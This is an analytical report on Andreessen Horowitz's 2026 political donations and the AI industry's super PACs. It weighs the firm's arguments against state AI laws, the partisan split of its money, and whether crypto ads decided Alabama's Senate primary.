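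Mike Masnick says in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that the agenda always seemed insincere because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. This is a fair point about Andreessen as a champion of small companies, but it doesn't show that startups are wrong about the rules they face.

Other critics look at what the startups do. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Johnston (2026) surveys 18 of the firm's investments. They include a company that runs fake accounts to make AI-generated ads look like posts from real people, and another that wants to normalize using AI to cheat in job interviews. Johnston chose the "most notorious" cases, so the survey doesn't show what a typical a16z company is like, but it does show that small companies can be harmful. The firm says that the law should target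 harmful uses of AI, and such a law might well apply to several companies on Johnston's list.

The claim that startups have no voice in Washington has held up worst. On the 2024 podcast, which Masnick quotes at length, the founders complained that Biden wouldn't meet them, and that neither would Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission while it was suing crypto companies, despite at least six requests. Their complaint about Gensler was reasonable, but by their own account they had already met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary.

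Their access improved greatly after Trump won. Andreessen has said he spent "half" his time at Mar-a-Lago helping with the transition, according to The New York Times' *Andreessen Horowitz Is Spending on Politics Like No Other*. Two former partners took senior government jobs, one of them working on AI regulation. In March 2026 Andreessen joined the president's council of advisers on science and technology. The firm also has its own lobbyists, recruited from both parties. Few other venture firms have tried to match its lobbying operation, according to TechCrunch's *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. The lack of a voice in Washington might have justified the 2024 donations, but it is a poor reason for those of 2026, at least where the firm's own portfolio is concerned.

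### The patchwork argument

The firm's policy staff kept the "Little Tech" slogan and applied it to AI, although Karpf had predicted that the firm would have a new slogan by 2026. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Matt Perault, who works on AI policy for the firm, explains that many of its companies have no general counsel or head of policy. They may consist of a couple of people and some engineers, with nobody assigned to follow state legislatures. This is the practical problem behind Andreessen's post that a "50-state patchwork" of AI laws would be a "startup killer".

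a16z's *Who Regulates AI* adds that states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in a single year, and that many of the laws would demand paperwork about how companies build models when they should be dealing with harmful uses. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and a donor to Leading the Future, goes further in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*. He claims that the biggest companies are "thrilled" at the idea of a patchwork, because only they could afford to comply with it.

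That claim is hard to believe. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) lists Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Andreessen among those who wanted to block state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives to the same super PAC as Lonsdale. If large AI companies stood to gain from fifty sets of rules, they would have little reason to pay to prevent them.

People with less at stake support the rest of the argument. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, quoted by Reason (2025), expects state laws to "impose substantial costs" without protecting consumers as intended. Arul Nigam, whose startup tests mental health chatbots for dangerous behaviour, said the patchwork of state laws hurts smaller companies in his field, according to TechCrunch's *Trump's AI executive order promises 'one rulebook'*. Even Alex Bores, whom Leading the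 Future later spent millions to defeat, agreed that a patchwork was "less than ideal". He told Pluribus News that he would prefer federal and international rules but that the administration wasn't interested in them.

The firm also makes a constitutional argument. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that trade even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that state legislatures can't take over a role that belongs to Congress. If it is right, courts could strike down the worst state laws without any super PAC spending, although lawsuits are slow and expensive for a startup.

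On the other side, Weinberg writes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that he has seen no systematic evidence of state AI laws materially slowing innovation. He also thinks several legislatures working in parallel will find ideas that a single regulator would miss. Most of the laws are so new that the lack of evidence doesn't settle much, but it does mean that "startup killer" is a prediction the firm has yet to show coming true.

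A stronger reply is that some of the bills the industry fought hardest hardly apply to startups. The firm campaigned against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill specifically protected startups and small models, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft and a16z set aside differences, join hands in plea*. Similarly, the RAISE Act, the New York law that Bores co-sponsored, places its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), so those duties wouldn't apply to Andreessen's ten-person startup. He could still argue that startups build on models that larger companies release, so a law that makes those companies more cautious may leave startups with less to work with. That is possible, but it is a different argument from saying that startups can't afford fifty lawyers.

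So the patchwork argument is quite good for laws that apply to companies of any size, such as rules for chatbots, but weak for laws about the largest models. Leading the Future's most famous campaign was over a law about the largest models.

### One national framework

Two political consultants run Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt runs Targeted Victory, a firm that serves Republicans. AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a press release from the launch, quotes them as saying the network existed "to make sure innovation wins". By May 2026 their language had softened. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Vlasto said he wanted a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that would create jobs, beat China and protect children.

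Critics doubt that the framework would ever arrive. In 2025 both the firm and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed and the Senate removed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). The moratorium would have stopped the states from regulating AI without creating a federal law in place of theirs. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, calls the usual comparison a false choice, arguing that the real alternative to a patchwork of state laws is "essentially zero enduring federal AI law".

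In December 2025 President Trump signed an order pressing states to drop their AI rules. It used the firm's reasoning that fifty state regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", a phrase from the order quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, welcomed the order, saying it gave builders space "while Congress finishes the job", according to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*.

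The following week, the firm brought lawmakers its own proposals, as The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reported. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm says that Congress doesn't have to choose between innovation and safety, and should both protect people from AI-related harms and help startups. This is a real answer to the charge that it wants no rules at all. But critics have reason to be suspicious, because the firm had twice supported getting rid of state laws before Congress had anything to replace them with.

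In July, Vlasto went further, denying in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) that Leading the Future was against state laws and pointing out that it supported the RAISE Act. The network did support the final version, after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. According to CNBC, the network then spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the tougher version.

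Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, sees the whole fight as one over who gets to write the law. The RAISE Act is a counterexample, since Leading the Future accepted that state law once its contents had changed. The opposing network, Public First, isn't committed to state laws on principle either. Its leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach". The two networks disagree mainly about how strong a federal law has to be before it should replace the state ones, which is a much narrower dispute than their advertising suggests.

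### Speech, disclosure and the voters

The free-speech defence comes from the Supreme Court rather than the founders' essays, neither of which mentions the First Amendment. The Court held in *Citizens United* that the government may not ban independent spending by corporations. The argument is that reaching voters costs money, so a limit on spending also limits how many people a speaker can reach, and the politicians who set the limit would be restricting criticism of themselves.

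This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the donations are illegal, and a serious objection to banning them. It doesn't address O'Farrell's criticism. His essay, which was also protected speech, asked his former partners to spend their money differently, and having a right to make the donations doesn't mean they should make them.

Disclosure is a better defence of this donor. All the money Leading the Future itself raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from the firm and its founders, and it reported their names, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Public First has been less open about its donors. Molly White's tracker lists $526.6 million in contributions from crypto and AI companies and people associated with them, and nobody could produce a comparable list for dark money.

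But donors who give openly can still pay for ads that mislead voters about why they oppose a candidate. In January an affiliate of Leading the Future ran an ad claiming that Bores had made his money developing technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. O'Farrell, who describes the ad, notes that Bores calls the allegations false. A voter who looked up the funders in the filings would have found Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, but would still have had to guess that the dispute was about AI regulation.

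O'Farrell overstates the point when he writes that the network didn't raise its money to make the case for its AI policy. An advocacy offshoot campaigned openly for a "uniform national approach", and Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* describes an effort costing millions. But the network chose subjects other than AI when it wanted to beat a candidate.

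Another defence is that voters still decide. Advertising can't force anyone to vote for a candidate, and O'Farrell himself expected voters to turn against the industry. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The defence is a reasonable reply to Scarborough's claim that donors were buying elections. It is a much weaker reply to the worry about intimidation, because voters never get to decide about an AI bill if a legislator drops it for fear of a $6 million attack.

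### Opponents' money and the right to argue back

When Vlasto and Moffatt launched Leading the Future, they said "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and called their network "the counterforce". Other donors do spend heavily. George Soros's spending was not far behind the firm's in May, and Public First has raised tens of millions for stronger AI safeguards.

The order of events weakens this defence, though. O'Farrell writes that Public First's founders set it up explicitly to counter Leading the Future, so its spending can't have been the reason for starting that network. Vlasto and Moffatt may have meant the researchers and advocacy groups already calling for regulation, who had influence but weren't running a $100 million election campaign.

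Soros isn't a good comparison either, because his money goes to Democrats in general and has little to do with AI rules. Billionaires' spending is also uneven between the two parties. Fortune (2026) reports that an analysis by Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive group, found that about 79 percent of the money from the 50 biggest-spending billionaire families had gone to Republicans by 1 March.

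There are two well-funded sides on AI itself, but *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the spending to divisions within the AI industry. Public First's money gives voters a second view from people who build AI, which is better than one view but still far from a debate in which everyone affected can afford to take part.

The most persuasive general argument is that an industry facing regulation should be able to argue its side. Companies know things about their products that legislators don't, and a badly written law could do lasting damage. "If we don't have the right policies, we risk ceding the future of AI," McCune wrote when Leading the Future launched. O'Farrell shares that fear, but replies that good regulation comes from "engaging seriously and earning trust", not from silencing debate.

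The firm does argue its side when it publishes a federal roadmap, or when Perault explains why a small startup can't follow fifty legislatures. Anyone can read those arguments and answer them, as Weinberg did. The right to argue your side is a good defence of that work. It is also a legal defence of the immigration ad against Bores, but that ad contained nothing about the industry's side of the argument over AI.

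## Whether the money went to "MAGA candidates"

Filings show that most of Andreessen Horowitz's money went to two networks that spend in both parties, which contradicts Joe Scarborough's claim that the firm was putting all its money behind MAGA candidates. But those networks spent more to support Republicans than Democrats, and nearly all the firm's other large gifts went to Republican groups. That contradicts Ben Horowitz's 2023 promise that the firm would be non-partisan.

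### Gifts to one party

About 11 percent of the $115.5 million went to the Republican National Committee and President Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Another 84 percent went to Fairshake and Leading the Future. The remaining $5 million or so went mostly to Republicans. By April, Follow the Crypto had recorded more than $2.8 million from the firm and its staff to other Republican party committees and allied super PACs, including nearly $300,000 to a fundraising committee for House Speaker Mike Johnson. Democratic party committees got far less. Gifts to individual politicians were much smaller and more evenly split between the parties. Follow the Crypto's *Ben Horowitz* lists gifts of $7,000, the maximum, to both Johnson's campaign and that of Ro Khanna, a Democrat.

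Scarborough was talking about what the firm was doing "right now", and its latest large gifts did favour Trump's side. The gift to the Republican National Committee and half of the MAGA Inc. money arrived in March 2026, according to the Times report that Common Dreams quotes. But Axios reported that the firm and its founders also gave Leading the Future $25 million in the first quarter of the year. More than three-quarters of their known large gifts in those three months therefore went to a network that supports both parties.

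Not every Republican candidate is a MAGA candidate. By April the firm's staff had given $36,000 to a fundraising committee for Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican senator who voted to convict Trump at his second impeachment trial. Public trackers sort candidates by party, not by loyalty to Trump, so any figure for Republicans overstates the share that went to MAGA candidates. Of the large recipients, only MAGA Inc. is clearly aligned with Trump.

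### What the two networks spent

The other 84 percent helped whichever candidates Fairshake and Leading the Future chose to advertise for. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, totals these independent expenditures by party in her Tech Influence Watch tracker. The June figures below, from Citation Needed's *Networks*, are the closest in date to Scarborough's remarks. The final figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

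| Network and date | For Republicans | For Democrats | Against Democrats | Against Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, June | $27.0 million | $17.7 million | $13.4 million | $0 |
| Leading the Future, June | $6.7 million | $5.1 million | $6.2 million | $0 |
| Leading the Future, end of cycle | $18.8 million | $10.6 million | $8.2 million | $0 |

Neither network had paid for an ad against a Republican, which is the best evidence in these figures for Scarborough's claim. An ad for one Republican in a primary does hurt the others, as it did in Alabama, but the networks attacked only Democrats by name.

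But those attacks mostly helped other Democrats. Leading the Future spent all $8.2 million of its attack money against Alex Bores, who was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Fairshake's spending against Democrats by June was almost certainly in primaries too, because the general election campaign had barely begun. White reports in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that Fairshake's targets included Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford in Illinois, who both won their primaries anyway.

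If the Bores money counts as spending in a Democratic race, Leading the Future split its $37.6 million evenly, with $18.8 million on each side. The even split was probably deliberate, at least at first. In the first quarter it sent $5 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission. It sent another $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, which the federal totals leave out.

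Republicans received 64 percent of what the network spent on helping candidates. Much of the gap between the parties comes from the $5.2 million it spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race.

Crypto money moved further towards Republicans during the autumn. On election day, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) put spending by all crypto PACs at $170.5 million, with $125.5 million boosting Republicans and $45 million helping Democrats. Fairshake's network accounts for most of the total, and a few smaller groups for the rest. The two sums add up to the total, so they must include attack ads, and White presumably counted an attack in a Democratic primary as help for another Democrat.

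One general election race accounts for a good part of the shift. Grigera Naón reported that crypto PACs put $40 million into the Ohio Senate race to support Sherrod Brown's Republican opponent. Without that race, the Republican share of crypto spending falls from 74 percent to about 66 percent, still well above Fairshake's share in June.

### The Democrats Leading the Future backed

Transformer's *Think Big* names 16 Democrats whom the network supported with advertising. The largest sums went to these five:

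| Candidate | Seat | Spending in support |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois, 2nd district | $1.43 million |
| Melissa Bean | Illinois, 8th district | $1.14 million |
| Ben McAdams | Utah, 1st district | $1.13 million |
| Ritchie Torres | New York, 15th district | $1.12 million |
| Joseph Morelle | New York, 25th district | $0.99 million |

Jackson, Bean and McAdams are former members of Congress who were trying to return, while Torres and Morelle were already in the House. Torres was also a favourite of the firm itself, whose staff had given about $138,000 to his committees by April. Even Andreessen, whose recorded gifts to politicians go almost entirely to Republicans, gave $10,000 to one of those committees.

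Some Democrats got an endorsement but little money. In April the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against big technology companies, called on Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam to disavow the network's endorsement because Trump's biggest backers in tech were paying for it. By December, Clarke was the only one of the five on Transformer's list, with about $290,000.

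The group was right about the donors, but its complaint is about the source of the money, not its effect. Andreessen's also having given to MAGA Inc. did not make Torres a Trump ally. A Democratic voter might still object to the endorsement, believing that a candidate shouldn't owe favors to Trump's donors, but that objection is about influence after the election.

### Why an industry pays for both parties

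Like most bills, the national AI law that Leading the Future wants would need 60 of the 100 Senate votes. Republicans had only 53, so the network also needed Democrats. Latin Times, citing Axios, describes the network's endorsements in Democratic primaries as part of an effort to build a bipartisan coalition on AI. Supporting Democrats is also a form of insurance. They did very well in November, and a donor with ties only to Republicans would have had to build new relationships.

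A network can therefore support candidates from both parties and still be completely one-sided about policy. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter money-in-politics rules, makes the critics' case on policy grounds. The center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes an "open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies". Horowitz could accept that description, since he had promised to choose politicians by their position on technology.

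The networks' choice of races fits this explanation. Americans for Financial Reform found that Fairshake and Leading the Future spend heavily in the primary of whichever party is likely to win the seat, often on candidates who are already likely to win. So the split between the parties depends partly on which seats come open, and $1.4 million for a Democrat in a safe Chicago seat is weak evidence of what the donors think of Democrats.

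The two networks also tend to work together. By late spring, White had found 15 races with both crypto and AI money. The Republican arms of Fairshake and Leading the Future had both spent money in seven of them, each time supporting the same candidate. In Jackson's Illinois district, AI money was spent on supporting one candidate and crypto money on attacking that candidate's opponent. White doubts this was a coincidence, because Josh Vlasto was a strategist for both networks. They could legally plan this together, because super PACs are barred from coordinating with candidates and parties but not with each other.

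The support for Democrats can also be read in a more partisan way, because Trump too wants to override state AI laws. A Democrat who votes for a national law that does so would be helping to carry out his policy, even after voting against him on everything else. Scarborough's supporters could use this argument, but it stretches the term "MAGA candidate" a long way. The term fits Clarke particularly badly. She has proposed federal rules for AI systems that affect housing, jobs and credit, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026). Supporting her makes sense for a network that cares mainly about who writes the rules, and much less sense for one that wants no rules or wants to help Trump.

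### The founders' endorsement of Trump

The founders themselves had openly supported Trump in the 2024 presidential race. That July, they recorded a 90-minute podcast to explain why. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said.

Hetzner reported at the time that they gave three main reasons. President Biden's Treasury wanted to tax people worth more than $100 million on their unrealised gains, the increase in value of assets they hadn't sold. Andreessen said startup founders would have to sell part of their companies every year to pay the tax, and that it would end venture capital. He also feared that Biden's executive order on AI would hand the industry to a cartel of large companies, an "OPEC of AI". Both men also complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission was trying to crush crypto through lawsuits.

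The AI and crypto complaints fit Horowitz's description of the firm as a one-issue voter. The proposed tax on very large fortunes, which Andreessen called "the final straw", is a harder case. If his account is right, it would have affected startups, but it would also have taken a great deal of money from Andreessen and Horowitz. That makes it hard to tell whether someone who changes sides over it is a one-issue voter or an ordinary rich Republican.

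Fortune (2024) reported that the founders would support Trump with their own money, not the firm's. Andreessen gave $4.5 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC, and about $845,000 to a joint fund for Trump's campaign and the Republican Party, according to the Revolving Door Project. Each founder gave MAGA Inc. $3 million in early 2025. Trump had already won and could not run for president again, so this money could not help elect him, but it could help his allies in Congress and keep the founders on good terms with him.

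In June 2026 Masnick argued on Techdirt that the founders' stated reason for supporting Trump no longer held, because Trump was by then "shutting down AI", and that their real reason was access to power. The donations don't show whether Masnick is right, because the firm and its founders had made nearly all of them before he wrote this.

### How much of the money helped Republicans

Lists of donors label the firm differently because they apply different tests. In October, CNBC found that 14 of the 20 largest donors had "exclusively or nearly exclusively" backed Republican candidates or aligned groups, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz wouldn't meet that test, because most of its money went to networks that back both parties. AFP, in Hürriyet Daily News, counts super PACs for AI and crypto as special-interest groups, separate from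 the parties. But if giving $10 million to one party's committees were enough to make a donor partisan, the firm's gifts to MAGA Inc. alone would make it a Republican donor.

In White's count as of October, 57 percent of all crypto and AI industry giving was "non-partisan / unknown" and 38 percent was "Republican," leaving about 5 percent for Democrats. She classifies money by the committee that received it, so a dollar to Fairshake counts as non-partisan even if it later pays for an ad supporting a Republican.

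A better measure would follow each dollar to the candidate it helped, but this can only be estimated because the networks pool their donors' money. The estimates here assume that Fairshake and Leading the Future used the firm's money in the same proportions as everyone else's, and they count attacks in Democratic primaries as spending on Democrats. Using the June figures and including direct gifts to Republican groups, about $56 million of the $115.5 million went to the Republican side, or just under half. Using end-of-cycle figures, with all crypto PACs standing in for Fairshake, the amount was about $76 million, or two-thirds.

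So Scarborough should have said "about half", and "Republicans" instead of "MAGA candidates". He could accurately have said that the firm's money favoured Republicans, increasingly as November approached, and that its founders were also major donors to Trump's super PAC.

The spending on Torres and Bean is good evidence that the firm will pay to elect a Democrat who agrees with it about AI or crypto. Horowitz's claim is true if that is all "non-partisan" means, but false if it means that the firm has no preference between the parties. The $12 million for MAGA Inc. and the $1.75 million for the Senate Leadership Fund are also hard to explain as one-issue giving, because those groups help Trump's allies and Senate Republicans in general, including any who would vote against the firm on AI.

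## Whether crypto money decided the Alabama Senate primary

Barry Moore would probably have won Alabama's Republican Senate nomination without the crypto industry's advertising. Fairshake spent more than $12 million supporting him, which may have decided which rival he faced in the runoff. But President Trump had endorsed Moore before Fairshake's first ad ran, another well-funded group was also advertising for him, and he won by a larger margin than ads alone usually produce.

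Joe Scarborough used Alabama as his example of donors buying an election. The race is a better example for the critics than most would be, because nearly all the outside money was on one side and voters couldn't use party labels to choose between the candidates.

### The candidates and the two votes

The seat opened because Senator Tommy Tuberville decided to run for governor. Three forecasters rated it solid or safe for Republicans, according to Ballotpedia's *Barry Moore and Jared Hudson advanced from the May 19 Republican primary*. The Republican nominee was therefore very likely to become a senator.

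Steve Marshall, the state's attorney general, led the polls in 2025. Trump endorsed Moore on 17 January 2026. On 10 February Fairshake's Republican arm, Defend American Jobs, announced it would spend $5 million to support Moore. Seven names were on the ballot on 19 May. Nobody won a majority, so the top two went to a runoff on 16 June.

| Candidate | Primary, 19 May | Runoff, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
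| Barry Moore | 39.2% (189,067 votes) | 55.8% (173,674 votes) |
| Jared Hudson | 25.6% (123,672) | 44.2% (137,545) |
| Steve Marshall | 24.5% (118,361) | – |
| Four others | 10.7% (51,441) | – |

When Scarborough spoke on 20 May, Moore had come first but had not yet won the nomination. WAKA 8's *CAMPAIGN 2026* (2026) reported that he won the seat in November, beating the Democrat Everett Wess by 54.7 percent to 45.2. It was the closest regular Senate election in Alabama since 1996, in a very good year for Democrats.

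Scarborough's phrase "three unknowns" fully fits only Hudson, a former Navy SEAL who narrowly lost an election for county sheriff in 2022. But Scarborough was partly right about the other two. In early March, 47 percent of likely Republican voters told one pollster that they were still undecided. A politician can hold office for years without most voters forming a view of him, which leaves room for advertising to work.

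### The money behind Moore

Defend American Jobs first bought about $1 million of advertising on 10 February, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). It spent $4.8 million on the runoff, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). MEXC's *Crypto PAC's $12 million Senate candidate, Barry Moore, wins Alabama GOP primary* (2026) puts the network's total for Moore at more than $12 million, its largest commitment to any candidate up to that point in the cycle. That leaves roughly $7 million for the months before the first vote.

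Defend American Jobs spent $27.2 million on independent expenditures in the first half of 2026, more than two-fifths of it on Moore's race. A second crypto group, Fellowship PAC, also supported him.

Yellowhammer News' *Nearly $5 million and counting, SuperPACS outspend candidates* added up broadcast advertising from stations' filings in late April. Moore and his supporters had bought about $4.8 million of television and radio time, while Hudson, Marshall and their supporters had bought less than $700,000 between them. Defend American Jobs accounted for $3.2 million of the pro-Moore total, about five times what outside groups had spent on the two rivals combined.

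Moore also had outside help from the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes. It spent nearly $6.8 million on the race through its super PAC and an affiliate called Alabama Freedom Fund, according to a statement by Club for Growth PAC. News From The States reported that Moore's campaign had spent $2.6 million by 1 July and Hudson's had spent $1.2 million. Without the crypto money, Moore would still have had more than $9 million behind him, much more than any opponent.

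Moore's outside support from Fairshake and the Club for Growth came to about $19 million, which was not unusual for the state. In the 2022 Senate primary, outside groups spent nearly $20 million to help Katie Britt, according to Bloomberg Government's *McConnell Allies Boost Katie Britt in Alabama Senate Runoff*. More than $7.5 million of that came from groups linked to Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader. In 2026, by contrast, a single industry supplied most of Moore's outside support.

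A rough estimate of Andreessen Horowitz's share of the $12 million in crypto money is $2–3 million. The firm's $47.5 million is about a quarter of the $193 million Fairshake had at the start of the election year, and a quarter of $12 million is about $3 million. As a share of the roughly $260 million that all crypto PACs had for the midterms, the firm's money is 18 percent, which gives about $2.2 million. Both figures are only illustrations, because Fairshake pools its donors' gifts, and they ignore any money left over from the firm's gifts for 2024. On either figure, Scarborough's main example involved less than 3 percent of the $115.5 million.

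Scarborough also conflated AI with crypto. The tech money in Alabama before 20 May came from crypto interests. AI money came later, in small amounts. American Mission (2026), the Republican arm of Leading the Future, reported spending $330,085 on Moore's runoff between 5 and 9 June, most of it on placing ads and sending text messages.

### What the polls showed before and after the ads

If the crypto ads made Moore the front-runner, his support should have jumped after they started on 10 February. Two pollsters surveyed the race often enough that each one's results can be compared over time.

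| Dates | Pollster | Moore | Marshall | Hudson | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December | The Alabama Poll | 12% | 30% | 8% | 46% |
| 16–19 January | Remington Research | 13% | 26% | 10% | 48% |
| 1–4 February | The Alabama Poll | 17% | 26% | 8% | 43% |
| 2–4 March | Remington Research | 22% | 16% | 12% | 47% |
| 22–24 March | The Alabama Poll | 23% | 21% | 19% | 34% |
| 5–7 May | Remington Research | 23% | 16% | 20% | 36% |

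Moore gained five points in The Alabama Poll between December and early February, a period that includes Trump's endorsement but none of the crypto ads. He gained another six by late March, after the five-week ad campaign. Some of the second gain reflects undecided voters choosing a candidate. Among those who named a candidate, Moore's share rose from about 22 percent to 30 percent before the ads and to 35 percent after them, so most of his rise came before the ads.

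This comparison is suggestive at best. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, nearly as large as the changes. The endorsement may also have taken time to influence voters, in which case some of Moore's gain in February and March would have come without any advertising.

Remington's polls are better evidence that the ads worked, but they don't separate the effect of three weeks of ads from that of Trump's endorsement. Between mid-January and early March, Moore rose nine points and Marshall fell ten. Remington conducted its January poll on the weekend of the endorsement, too early to capture much of the reaction, so Moore's gain includes both effects.

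The following two months are harder for the critics to explain. Defend American Jobs ran ads in every major Alabama television market in April, yet Moore rose only from 22 to 23 percent in Remington's polls between early March and early May. Hudson gained eight points over the same period with a small fraction of the money. ABC News' *Trump-backed Moore wins GOP runoff for US Senate in Alabama* (2026) credits Hudson's attacks on Moore's long-standing ties to Washington with forcing him into a competitive runoff. Moore might have lost ground in April without the ads, but polls can't show whether he would have.

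Money didn't help everyone who spent it. Rodney Walker, a businessman and cattle farmer, put $2 million into his campaign, far more than Hudson's campaign had spent by late April, but finished fourth with 4.1 percent of the vote.

Marshall's decline also has an explanation that doesn't involve crypto ads. Alabama Political Reporter (2026) found in his quarterly report that his campaign raised almost $180,000 in the first three months of 2026 and spent about $253,000. A front-runner who has just lost the president's endorsement to a rival will struggle to raise money. Without money he can't answer $3 million of advertising, and the unanswered ads make it even harder to raise more.

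### Ads about an endorsement

The first crypto ad promoted Trump's endorsement of Moore. Knowles's *Crypto super PAC affiliate drops $5 million on Barry Moore* describes a five-week campaign on broadcast television, Fox News and streaming services. The super PAC affiliate praised Moore as a leader who would "make America the crypto capital" only in its press release. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* found Defend American Jobs active in 11 congressional races between 11 and 24 May, promoting its chosen Republicans as "in lockstep with President Trump".

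This makes it almost impossible to separate the effect of the ads from that of the endorsement. An endorsement only works on voters who hear about it. Suppose a voter likes Trump, has no opinion of Moore, and learns from a crypto-funded ad that Trump has endorsed him. If that decides her vote, both the endorsement and the ad were necessary, so there is no meaningful way to divide the credit between them.

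If the crypto group had stayed out of the race, a voter might well have heard about Trump's endorsement of Moore from someone else. The Club for Growth was running its own ads about it, Moore talked about it constantly, and Trump repeated it shortly before the runoff. The crypto ads mattered only for voters whom none of these had reached, or who needed to hear the message more often. There may have been many such voters in February, when few others were advertising, but there must have been fewer by June.

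Without Trump's endorsement, Defend American Jobs would have had $12 million and a much weaker message about a congressman with 12 percent support among Republican voters. It might not have spent the money at all. The group announced its campaign three and a half weeks after the endorsement, and a super PAC that wants senators to be grateful to it has good reason to wait for Trump's choice. Fairshake also put $735,000 into the Oklahoma primary that Kevin Hern won in the same week as the runoff, and Trump had endorsed Hern too. A network that chooses candidates this way will win many races even if its ads have no effect.

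Trump's endorsement doesn't guarantee a win in Alabama. Luther Strange lost the 2017 Senate primary despite it, as Ballotpedia notes, while Tuberville won with it in 2020 and Britt in 2022. In 2026 the candidates he endorsed had mostly won, though his candidate for governor of Iowa lost in June. The Cook Political Report's *Alabama Senate 2026* (2026) treated the runoff as a victory for Trump and noted that Moore had support from across the party, including from Senate Majority Leader John Thune.

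The closest thing to a test of crypto money without Trump is Illinois's Democratic Senate primary. Fairshake spent more than $10 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton, and she won. Her win shows that $10 million isn't always enough to decide a Senate primary. It doesn't prove that the Alabama ads failed, because attacking a Democrat in Illinois differs in many ways from supporting a Republican in Alabama.

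### What research says about advertising and votes

One of the two main ways political scientists measure whether campaigns change votes is the field experiment, in which a campaign picks at random which voters to contact and researchers later compare them with the voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

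The usual explanation is that most voters already learn what they want to know from party labels. A leaflet won't persuade a lifelong Republican to vote for a Democrat. In a primary all the candidates have the same label, and Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. So their finding of zero effect doesn't apply to Alabama in May or June. It would apply better to November, when Moore faced a Democrat. Most of the 49 experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail, so they are a weaker guide to the effects of television ads.

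Television advertising is hard to study by experiment because an ad reaches everyone in a market at once. Researchers instead compare neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar people see different numbers of ads. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) did this for the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012 in *Political Advertising and Election Results*. When one party's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between places, its lead in the vote grew by about half a percentage point. Overall turnout hardly changed, and the ads seemed to work mostly by changing which party's supporters voted.

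Half a point is tiny next to the margins in Alabama, but that estimate comes from presidential races, where the candidates are the best-known politicians in the country. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw used similar comparisons for elections from 2000 to 2018, from president down to state treasurer. They found that ads had much larger effects in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates. Unlike Spenkuch and Toniatti, they concluded that ads work mainly by persuading people.

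Both lines of research suggest that a Senate primary is a good place to spend money on ads. Party labels don't distinguish the candidates, many voters are undecided, and in Alabama one candidate had most of the airtime. But neither set of television results comes from primaries. In a Republican primary, a president's endorsement also partly replaces the party label by giving voters who know little else a reason to choose a candidate. Ads on other subjects should then matter less, while ads that tell voters about the endorsement could matter more.

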